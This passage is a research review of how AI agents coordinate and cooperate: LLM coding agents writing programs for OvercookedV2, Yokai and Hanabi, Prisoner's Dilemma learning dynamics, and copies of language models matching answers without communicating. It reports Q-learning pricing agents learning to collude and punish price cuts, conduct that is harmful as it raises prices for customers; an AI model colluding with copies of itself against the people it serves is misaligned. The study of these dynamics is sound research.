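Nearly all the programs relied on the light, although the models' written reasoning mentioned the safe option. The models avoided that option because it meant giving up 5 points. Each same-model figure comes from only three pairs of programs, so the differences between models may be partly luck. Even so, copies of one model clearly didn't always choose the same code. Two sessions of Claude Opus 4.5 have the same weights but can write programs as incompatible as agents from separate training runs.

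The models tended to treat their own choice as the natural one. In one two-player game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that "on" should mean cat because turning the light on is the "action" and cat is the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that "on" should mean dog because a light is a warning. Some programs put the words in alphabetical order, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which reverses the code. Hayler and colleagues note that even alphabetical order varies between languages, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

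Shared associations did help in some games, including a small card game in which two codes each earn 10 points and a safe choice earns 8. Nearly all the programs matched the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2 in order, and programs by different models averaged 9.53 points. Methods that ignore names would have to make the safe choice and earn 8.

In a lever game, the same kind of association hindered coordination. One lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest, at 1.01, and another was marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either lever would have been a good choice if all the players had chosen it.

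More capable models weren't reliably better. As players, two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, while several larger ones signalled. Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's score with a copy of itself fell from 3.23 to 0.86, because reasoning for longer made it more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 improved, from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time.

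### A shared written principle

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short text about coordination, which doesn't mention cats, dogs or lights. It tells the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and suggests checking whether an equivalent signal could replace the chosen one and whether the players could swap roles.

The text worked very well for players in Cat and Dog. Pairings among four models (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) averaged about 2.9 points without it, with five games per pairing, and every pairing scored exactly 5 with it. Examples of good coordination in other games were less reliable. For the models that wrote programs, the text raised the average score between different models from −0.51 to 4.46, but lowered the average for a program paired with itself from 9.75 to 5.50.

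The principle serves the same purpose as the training method that designers agree on in advance. Like off-belief learning, it can also keep agents from forming useful conventions. In a ten-round game, which gives players time to establish a code, two instances of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points without the text. With it, they averaged 50.0, taking the safe option every round and never trying to build a convention. The text also gave programs little benefit in most of the other games.

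### Coding agents that could play with strangers

Chirra and colleagues got a much more favourable result with newer models and a different procedure. They used coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for writing, running and correcting programs. Each agent received the rules of a game and had two hours to write a program to play it. The agent could test its program only by having it play with copies of itself, but was told to make it play well with programs that other agents had written independently. The finished program played without further help from the model.

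Every model wrote six programs per game, each in a new session with no access to the others. Chirra and colleagues also varied the wording of the instructions so that programs wouldn't match just because the prompts were identical. The table compares the two strongest models with the best earlier training method in each OvercookedV2 kitchen. The models' scores are listed with self-play first, then cross-play.

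| Kitchen | Best earlier method, cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

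Programs written by different companies' models also worked together. In every kitchen and every version of Yokai, pairs of programs by different models beat the best earlier cross-play score, and the combination of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best.

The Test-Time Protocol kitchens are especially informative because agents have to work out what a signal means while they play. In one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, the agent that knows the recipe puts a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the cook adds. It reuses signals that produced the right ingredient and tries a different signal if the cook does nothing. The cook in the same program treats a changed signal as a correction and can set aside the wrong dish. One of Claude Fable 5.1's cooks tracks 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals and updates them after deliveries. These programs can find a shared signaling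 code during the game, so they don't need to start with one.

In the easier nine-card version of Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.5 points with themselves and 7.3 with one another. Agents from separate runs of other-play, the best earlier method, averaged 4.8 together. When agents had to remember the cards themselves, earlier methods scored almost nothing, while Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 with one another. With sixteen cards, both models' programs reached 8.0.

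Hanabi was harder for them. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is difficult to write a program that keeps track of everything a long series of moves implies about hidden cards. Their results with two players were:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows written conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
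| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The coding agents scored lower than the trained networks when paired across runs, but played much better with the bot that follows human players' written conventions. Giving Claude Fable 5.1 a description of those conventions brought its score close to 21.05, which is what the bot scores when paired with itself. For the last row, Chirra and colleagues trained a network by self-play with a strong entropy bonus and rewarded it for choosing the same moves as a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from the conventions. The program steered the network towards conventions that people use, and the network learned to play them more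 skilfully.

### How much the models already knew

The models might have done well because they had read about these games in training. Chirra and colleagues asked four of them to name the six OvercookedV2 kitchens and draw their layouts. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any, but its programs still beat every earlier method in cross-play. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but none of the models drew a layout exactly. The models knew the Hanabi conventions better, scoring 83% to 89% on questions about the rules and 42% to 75% on worked examples.

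Chirra and colleagues also designed two new kitchens. In Block Grid, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 74 points when each was paired with itself and 66 when they were paired with one another. An ordinary self-play method scored 90 and 31. In Pipeline Cook, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 81 and 77, and the self-play method scored 80 and 36.

These tests make it unlikely that the models simply remembered solutions, but they don't rule out help from more general shared knowledge, such as how cooks usually divide up a kitchen or how programmers usually break ties. Chirra and colleagues accept this, and point out that people also rely on common knowledge when they work with strangers. For copies of one model, or models trained on similar text, this knowledge may partly substitute for the joint training that self-play agents use to learn to coordinate.

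### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the difference comes from the models. When Chirra and colleagues repeated the earlier procedure, in which a model writes a program in one attempt, GPT-6 Astra beat the best trained networks in cross-play in nine of ten tasks.

Repeated testing accounts for more of the agents' success in cross-play. Across three models and ten tasks, programs that the agents had tested and revised did better in cross-play than programs written in a single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons. But revision could make a weaker model's programs less compatible. In the simple Test-Time Protocol kitchen, it raised GPT-5.6 Luna's self-play score from 26 to 54 and lowered its cross-play score from 26 to 8. Luna could test its programs only against themselves, so it may have developed private conventions despite its instructions.

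The tasks also differ. A cook who misreads a signal in OvercookedV2 can see the result and try again, whereas Cat and Dog ends after one guess. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies. The programs it wrote as a coding agent averaged between 129 and 202 points in cross-play in the six kitchens, but as Alice in Cat and Dog it still signalled with the light about nine times in ten. Newer models can often coordinate with unfamiliar partners when they have time to adapt, but they may still fail to coordinate when they have to commit to an arbitrary code immediately.

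In their last comparison, Chirra and colleagues changed only the goal, asking the same models to write OvercookedV2 programs that would score as highly as possible in self-play. Stronger models scored higher in self-play, but the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores also grew, because the stronger models were better at inventing specialised conventions. When the goal was to do well with strangers, stronger models scored higher in cross-play.

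Greater ability therefore doesn't by itself make agents compatible. It makes them better at whatever kind of coordination their instructions or training reward.

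## Does a shared policy make agents cooperate when their interests conflict?

In most of the games discussed so far, the agents shared a single reward, so anything that helped one helped the other. But copies of an AI system can also have conflicting interests, as when a buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant run on the same model and haggle over a price. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a standard model of such conflicts, and a little algebra shows when copies learn to cooperate in it.

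### One round between two copies

The players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose one copy cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. The first copy's expected reward is:

u(p, q) = 3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

Suppose the training program credits each copy's actions only with that copy's own reward and treats the partner as part of the surroundings. It then follows the slope of u when p changes and q stays the same:

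slope = −(1 + q)

This is negative for every q, so training makes cooperation less likely. Shared weights keep p and q equal, but each copy's experience still pushes the shared p down. With the step size of 0.05 from the lever games, a policy that starts at p = 0.9 reaches 0 after 13 updates, and each copy's expected reward falls from 2.89 points to 1.

Now suppose the program takes into account that a change in the weights changes both copies. It sets q equal to p before working out the slope:

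J(p) = −p² + 3p + 1, with slope 3 − 2p

This slope is never less than 1, so the same weights learn to cooperate. A policy that starts at p = 0.1 reaches 1 after 10 updates.

The two slopes differ by one term. Cooperating more often costs a copy 1 + p through its own action, but the other copy's matching change brings it 4 − p:

3 − 2p = −(1 + p) + (4 − p)

The first program leaves out the second term. A programmer can restore it by crediting each action with the sum of both players' rewards, and this also works when the players have separate networks.

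| | Credit for own reward only | Credit for both rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | −(1 + q), learns to defect | 3 − 2q, learns to cooperate |
| Shared weights | −(1 + p), learns to defect | 3 − 2p, learns to cooperate |

In this game, the way the program credits reward decides whether the agents cooperate, and sharing weights makes no difference.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, found the same contrast in two larger games. In Coins, two players move around a 5 by 5 board collecting coins, and each player has a colour. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The second game is a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. Self-play agents trained on their own rewards grabbed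 every coin and tried to score in Pong. Those trained on the sum of both players' rewards took only coins of their own colour and gently hit the ball back and forth.

The agents that learned from the summed reward did well with each other but had no defence against a selfish partner. The table gives the row player's average points in Coins.

| Player | With a partner trained on summed reward | With a partner trained on its own reward |
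|---|---|---|
| Trained on summed reward | 68 | −56 |
| Trained on its own reward | 109 | 2 |

Training on summed reward therefore suits agents that will interact only with their own copies. An agent that may also interact with agents that aren't copies needs to make its cooperation depend on what its partner does.

### Repeated games

Selfish players can have a reason to cooperate if they meet again and remember what happened, because defecting now may cost them the partner's cooperation later. Several simple rules use only the previous round:

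| Rule | After both cooperated | After only one cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

Two copies that follow grim trigger or Pavlov will cooperate as long as neither makes a mistake, but ordinary self-play may still fail to find these rules. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted 20 rounds on average. They used policy gradient methods, which, like the calculations above, adjust action probabilities in the direction that increases reward. The agents could remember the last round, and each game began as if both had just cooperated. Even so, they reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoff for defecting was so low that the game was no longer a dilemma.

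The first training updates help explain the failure. An untrained partner acts roughly at random, so defecting against it has no later consequences. With the payoffs above, defecting against a partner that cooperates half the time earns an average of 3 points a round, while cooperating earns 1.5. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and after that, an agent that cooperates alone loses points.

Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one cooperative and one selfish policy and built an agent that switches between them. The agent estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again. In Coins, this agent averaged 63 points with a copy of itself and −14 against a selfish agent. A selfish partner earned 32 points against it, while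 a cooperative partner earned 65.

### How Q-learning copies can learn to cooperate

A different learning method can get two copies out of mutual defection without such a design. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study Q-learning, which keeps a table of the total reward to expect from each action in each situation. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the best estimate for the next situation. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count.

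Pavlov has to be stable before copies can settle on it. A player that defects against a Pavlov partner gains in that round, but both players then defect in the next round before they return to cooperation. The gain must be smaller than the discounted loss:

γ > (payoff for defecting alone − payoff for mutual cooperation) / (payoff for mutual cooperation − payoff for mutual defection)

With the usual textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition is γ > (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. Bertrand and colleagues' result therefore doesn't cover these payoffs, because γ can't exceed 1. If defecting alone earns 4 instead of 5, the condition becomes γ > 0.5.

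An example with γ = 0.6 shows how the copies learn. Defecting forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 in total, and cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5. Suppose the shared table starts like this, and both copies have just defected:

| Previous round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 3.5 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 7 |

The copies then go through three stages:

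- Both copies defect, because 5 is more than 3.5. The estimate of 5 falls towards 2.5, the true value of defecting forever. When it drops below 3.5, both copies try cooperating.
- After they cooperate, defecting still has the higher estimate, so they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This is lose-shift. The estimate of 7 falls towards about 4.4, the value of alternating. When it drops below 6, the copies start cooperating after mutual cooperation too.
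- The copies now follow Pavlov and cooperate every round. The estimate of 6 rises towards 7.5, so they have no reason to switch back.

The starting estimates have to be optimistic enough. If the 3.5 had been 2, defecting would always have looked better and the copies would never have tried cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues prove that copies which start by defecting and do not explore will reach Pavlov if three conditions hold. The first estimate for cooperating must lie between the values of constant defection and alternating (2.5 and 4.4 here). The second must lie between the values of alternating and constant cooperation (4.4 and 7.5). The estimate for defecting after mutual defection must start below the second estimate for cooperating.

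Sharing a table helps here because both copies switch to cooperation in the same round, so the first attempt earns 3 points. Each copy's reward therefore includes the benefit of the other's matching change. An agent that switched alone would have earned 0, and its estimate for cooperating would have fallen. Sharing weights made no difference in the single-round calculation because each copy chose at random independently, so neither was more likely to cooperate when the other did.

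Random exploration disturbs this matching. Bertrand and colleagues prove only that copies that explore rarely and learn in small steps will probably reach either Pavlov or lose-shift. Copies that follow lose-shift cooperate only every other round. In simulations with γ = 0.6, no cooperation appeared when the exploration rate was 0.2.

Bertrand and colleagues also tested a small neural network, which learned to defect by playing 500 steps against a random partner. It then played itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%, and learned the Pavlov strategy after about 6,000 steps. Their proofs depend on self-play, but they cite simulations in which separate Q-learners also cooperated most of the time. Sharing a Q-table may therefore make cooperation easier to learn, but it may not be necessary.

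### Pricing agents

Cooperation between competing firms can harm customers. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learning agents to set prices in a simulated market. Each agent had its own Q-table, earned its own firm's profit and saw both firms' prices from the previous round. They scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the most the two firms could earn together.

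After training, pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.87. They had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price. This resembles the conditional cooperation that Lerer and Peysakhovich's policy-gradient agents failed to learn.

The collusion depended on which partner an agent faced. When Eschenbaum and colleagues paired agents from different training runs of the same market, profits fell on average to the competitive level, and further play with fixed policies didn't restore them. Two pairs could settle on the same high price but respond differently to a price cut, so the punishments were partly arbitrary conventions, like the signals Hanabi agents develop in self-play. When the new rival also had different costs, the score fell by 72% on average.

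Agents that kept learning with the new partner eventually colluded again. But the original training had taken more than two million rounds on average, and Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt that firms could afford to relearn in a real market.

Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each agent see only its own previous price. High prices now survived a change of partner, at least in markets where the agents had learned to set them. The agents couldn't see a rival's price cut or respond to it, so no threat of punishment was holding prices up. They conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate how they design their pricing software.

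Competing firms might also buy pricing software from the same supplier. If the supplier deployed two agents that had trained together, they wouldn't face the change of partner that broke up collusion in these tests. The experiment didn't pair an agent with an exact copy of itself, so it doesn't show whether an agent's punishments would work against its copy.

Later evidence is mixed. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) calls trained pricing algorithms "easy to fool" and a significant risk to any firm that runs them without close supervision. Bertrand and colleagues, however, cite a 2024 study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only if several competitors used it. That pattern is consistent with collusion between programs, but it doesn't show how the programs kept prices high.

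### A signal of similarity

Copies could also cooperate in a single round if each could tell how similar the other was to itself and respond to that. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine two people who each choose a policy to play for them. Before acting, each policy receives one number that measures, with some noise, how different the two policies are.

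In the simplest example, the payoffs are again 4, 3, 1 and 0, so a player who cooperates gives the other player 3 points and a player who defects keeps 1 point. Each policy has a threshold and receives a number equal to the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. It cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold.

If both people choose a threshold of 1, both policies always cooperate and earn 3 points. Now suppose one person lowers the threshold by a small amount d in order to defect more often. The gap between the thresholds is now d, so both policies receive higher numbers. The changed policy cooperates with probability 1 − 2d and the other with probability 1 − d. The person who made the change expects:

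3(1 − d) + 1 × 2d = 3 − d

Either person who makes the change loses d points. Mutual defection is also stable, because two policies with thresholds of 0 or less defect even against exact copies.

Learning agents tend to settle into mutual defection by default. Oesterheld and colleagues built a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation scores −1 for each player and full defection scores −5. They alternately trained two neural networks, each to do as well as possible against the other's current policy. In 26 runs, the networks generally ended in mutual defection and averaged −5.26, although they received a signal of how similar they were throughout.

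The researchers then added a first stage in which each network learned to score well both with a copy of itself and against randomly generated policies. Training with a copy credits the weights with what both copies do, as in the slope 3 − 2p. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage, but lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average over all 28 was −2.77.

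An ordinary self-play agent meets neither of this account's requirements, because it receives no trustworthy information about how similar its partner is and its training doesn't teach it to cooperate only with similar partners.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that need no separate similarity score. A standard agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions and treats its own policy as outside that world. The paper's agents also predict their own actions, using one model of themselves and their environment.

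Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. Suppose two identical copies play one round with the original payoffs. If a copy is certain that the other will do the same, it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Some of Kundu and colleagues' language models used this evidential reasoning.

The theory gives a reason to expect similarity. Its most general agents start out preferring simpler descriptions of the world, and a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

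Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of stable outcome. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions relate to other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given how similar the agents actually are. An agent that wrongly thinks a stranger is its twin could be in a subjective embedded equilibrium but not an embedded one.

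Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if the agents' initial beliefs give some probability to the true world, including all the agents in it. This condition is hard to meet. If agent 1 starts to consider agent 2's policy possible, agent 1's own best policy may change. Agent 2 may not have considered that new policy, and doing so may change agent 2's policy in turn. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that idealised agents can avoid this endless loop.

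In ordinary self-play, the agent has no model that predicts its own next action together with its partner's, and it doesn't base its choice on what that choice implies about a copy. Language models are somewhat closer to having such a model, because they learn to predict whole sequences of text that can include both actions and their results. But Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers usually use this predictive model only as a starting point for standard reinforcement learning.

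Kundu and colleagues propose a simpler formula that connects this kind of reasoning to the single-round game. If an agent changes its policy, it expects its partner to make the same change with probability b. With the original payoffs, the slope becomes:

−(1 + p) + b(4 − p)

When b is 0, this is the slope for an agent credited only with its own reward. When b is 1, it is 3 − 2p, the slope for two copies that change together. Mutual defection is stable if b is at most 1/4, and mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 2/3. Between those values, the stable policy is to cooperate some of the time. An agent that reasons this way could therefore cooperate with a partner that is merely similar to it. However, b is what the agent believes, so two copies that do change together will still defect if their training or reasoning treats b as 0.

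### Language models in social dilemmas

Recent language models mostly defect when they play a single round and have no information about how similar the other players are. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar social dilemmas. They told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models, including each model with itself. All but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time, with or without extended reasoning, so two copies of a recent model did no better than two different recent models.

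The researchers then changed the rules of the games to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They scored the results on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. They also simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
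| New partners, with a record of each partner's recent games | 0.32 | Not simulated |
| The same, with records of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 | Not simulated |
| A mediator that can play on the models' behalf | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts that transfer points depending on actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, cooperation can be stable under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller of the two reputation systems, so the differences reflect how well the models used each one. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators are easier to understand, whereas with a reputation system the models have to work out what a partner's history means. The averages combine all the pairings, so they don't show whether copies of one model used these rules better than different models did.

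In Kundu and colleagues' similarity tests, six models switched fully from defection to cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent, cooperating 70% of the time at a score of 80% but stopping at higher scores. Similarity-based cooperation was much harder in games with more than two players.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also reacted to similarity scores that were only random noise. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated the other model as very similar to themselves. An agent that judges others this way might cooperate with its copies, but also with a stranger that would exploit it. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended more on whether agents expected their partner to reason as they did than on whether both were the same model.

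Training a model further on its own reward can remove any willingness it had to cooperate. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items. They removed the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma and labelled its actions A and B so the models couldn't rely on having read about it. With standard reinforcement learning, the models' rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games.

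Piche and colleagues then trained models with a method called Advantage Alignment. It reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has done worse. Models trained this way earned more together and resisted exploitation. The method needs both agents' rewards during training, but the finished model doesn't need them.

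In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate using ordinary reinforcement learning by changing the partners they trained with. The agents were small sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game, and they played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with simple rules chosen at random. It wasn't told which kind of partner it had, so it had to work out how to respond from the partner's moves.

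Weis and colleagues used three further experiments to trace how this cooperation arose. Agents that practised against the random rules learned to adapt to a partner during a game. A new agent could exploit one of these agents by keeping the larger share of the points while leaving it just enough to make cooperation worthwhile. When two such exploiters trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both ended up cooperating.

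Without the random rules, agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting. So did agents that had the full mix of partners but were told at the start of each game which kind they faced. In the similarity-based accounts, agents can cooperate because they know their partner is like them. Here, agents learned from their own rewards and cooperated because they had to study their partner's moves, and knowing the partner's kind removed that need.

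## Do copies of one language model make matching choices without communicating?

Self-play agents agree because they trained together, but copies of a language model usually have not trained with each other. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether they still make matching choices. Researchers have two instances answer the same question or act in the same scene without exchanging messages, then count how often their choices match.

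### Naming a city, with and without a reason to match

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, put twelve open-ended questions to 16 language models and 301 people. Each question asked for any member of a category, such as a city, a colour, a disease, a month or a positive number. There were three versions, which the researchers call treatments:

- Picking: give any valid answer.
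- Matching: give a valid answer, and earn a reward only if another player gives the same one.
- Divergence: give a valid answer, and earn a reward only if another player gives a different one.

Each person answered all twelve questions in one version and could earn a $1 bonus. The models received no money, but in the last two versions their prompts described a reward and said that the other player was another language model. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times in each version, each time in a new session so that no copy could influence another. They collected the answers in November 2025. The models included GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller open models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.

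The agreement rate is the chance that two answers drawn at random from different sessions are the same. If 40 of 50 copies say Tokyo and 10 say Paris, the rate is:

(40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49) = 0.67

A player's chance of a reward equals the agreement rate in the matching treatment, and 1 minus the agreement rate in the divergence treatment. The table gives averages over the twelve questions.

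| Players | Picking | Matching | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies of the same model matched more than twice as often as people did when matching earned a reward, but also nearly seven times as often when matching lost them the reward. In all three treatments, each of the 16 models agreed with its own copies more than people agreed with each other.

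### Is the agreement only shared bias?

Copies could agree often simply because they have the same habits. A commenter raised this objection to *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment in which five models from different companies, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, tried to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts. All five answered 7 for "a number between 1 and 10" and "pond" for "a minor lake", which the commenter called "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". The author replied that the models' written reasoning discussed which answers other models would choose, but agreed that a baseline with no reward for matching would be interesting.

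In Ballestero and colleagues' picking treatment, which provides this baseline, copies agreed 58% of the time when nothing depended on agreeing. Shared habits could therefore account for most of the 72%, but not the other 14 points, since only the instructions changed and the models and questions stayed the same.

The matching and divergence prompts also told the models to think thoroughly, while the picking prompt did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added this request to the picking prompt for the 14 models that were still available, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45%. The original comparison therefore probably understates how much the incentive to match raises agreement.

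The models also changed their answers when matching was rewarded, which they would not have done if they were merely repeating their habits. When they could name any positive number, they mostly picked 7 or 42, and picked 1 only 6% of the time. When matching was rewarded, they picked 1 in 79% of cases. Their most common letter changed from A to E, and their most common city from Tokyo to Paris.

The objection fits some models better than others. Gemma 3 27B agreed with its copies 92% or 93% of the time in every treatment, as if the incentives made no difference. Ten of the 16 models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Averaging Ballestero and colleagues' figures for these ten gives an agreement rate of 51% in picking and 71% in matching, while the average for the other six rises only from 70% to about 75%. Not every reasoning model agreed more often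 in matching, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell from 89% to 79%.

The incentive effect shows that many models try to match, but not that they take advantage of their partner being a copy. Pairs of different models agreed 16 points more often when rewarded for matching, about the same gain as copies. Copies agreed roughly 20 points more often than different models in all three treatments, including the one with no reward for agreement. Identical weights therefore seem to help mainly by giving copies the same habits. Deliberate matching may itself be such a habit, if both copies look for the most obvious answer.

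### Why copies struggle to give different answers

Shared habits are a disadvantage when copies are rewarded for giving different answers. In their written reasoning, the models usually planned to choose something obscure, but two copies that both look for an obscure answer may find the same one. In the divergence treatment, a fifth of the shapes the models named were pentagons. As in the XOR game, copies with identical inputs can give different answers only by chance.

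Reasoning helped models avoid matching their copies here too. The ten reasoning models gave the same answer as their copies 17% of the time on average, compared with 44% for the other six. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, still matched its copy 11% of the time, compared with 4% for people. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Ballestero and colleagues tested several ways of reducing unwanted matches:

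- Different models. Pairing a model with a different one cut agreement from 27% to 8%, the largest improvement that did not require new instructions.
- Temperature. This setting controls how random a model's choice of words is. The highest setting lowered agreement between copies in all three treatments, and the lowest setting raised it. A user who turns up the temperature to help copies differ therefore makes them worse at matching. At both extremes, people remained better at differing and models better at matching.
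- Personas. The researchers told each copy to answer as a particular person, using the age, occupation and other traits of one of 50 human participants. This brought the copies' agreement rates closer to those of people, but they still matched too often when they should have differed.
- Instructed randomisation. The researchers asked 14 models to list 100 valid answers, or all of them for letters and months, and then to pick one from the list at random. Two copies that both did this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models had only been told to differ.

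The last test shows that the models can give many valid answers and spread their choices more widely than they usually do, but they still don't pick evenly. Ten of the questions have 100 possible answers each, one has 26 letters and one has 12 months, so random picks would match only about 2% of the time. Giving the copies different procedures worked better than asking both to randomise. When one copy picked at random from its list and the other followed the ordinary divergence instructions, agreement fell to 4%, as low as for people.

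In a numerical example from the paper, two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants. Each agent can concentrate on either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both agents concentrate on the same type of document, they make the same mistakes, and 69% of each firm's hires are highly productive. If they concentrate on different types, 73% are.

### Choosing from a list

Models can answer open-ended questions with responses that are common in their training data. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a fixed list of options for each question. They used 28 questions from an earlier experiment with around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players either picked an option they liked, guessed what a partner would choose, or tried to choose the same option as the partner. The study covers more than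 20 models, but its main analysis concerns older open ones: the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, the 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2 and 2.5, and two sizes of GPT-oss.

The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement among five options scores 5. Each model column in the table combines answers from several versions of the same model family, so the players are closely related but not always exact copies.

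| Questions | Task | People | Llama 3 family | Qwen 2 family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models scored much higher than people when nobody was trying to match, but people closed most of the gap when they tried. People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham from the picking task to the matching task, while neither model family gained more than 0.3. When Aharon and colleagues combined the answers of all seven main models, people did clearly better than the models on the Nottingham questions.

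The models did worst on questions where people relied on shared culture. One question gave a choice of five times in the week, and people trying to match mostly chose Saturday night. The models tended to split between two options. When the researchers told them to decide as a person from Nottingham would, nearly all chose Saturday night and their score rose to 4.74. Another question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979, the only prime number in the list.

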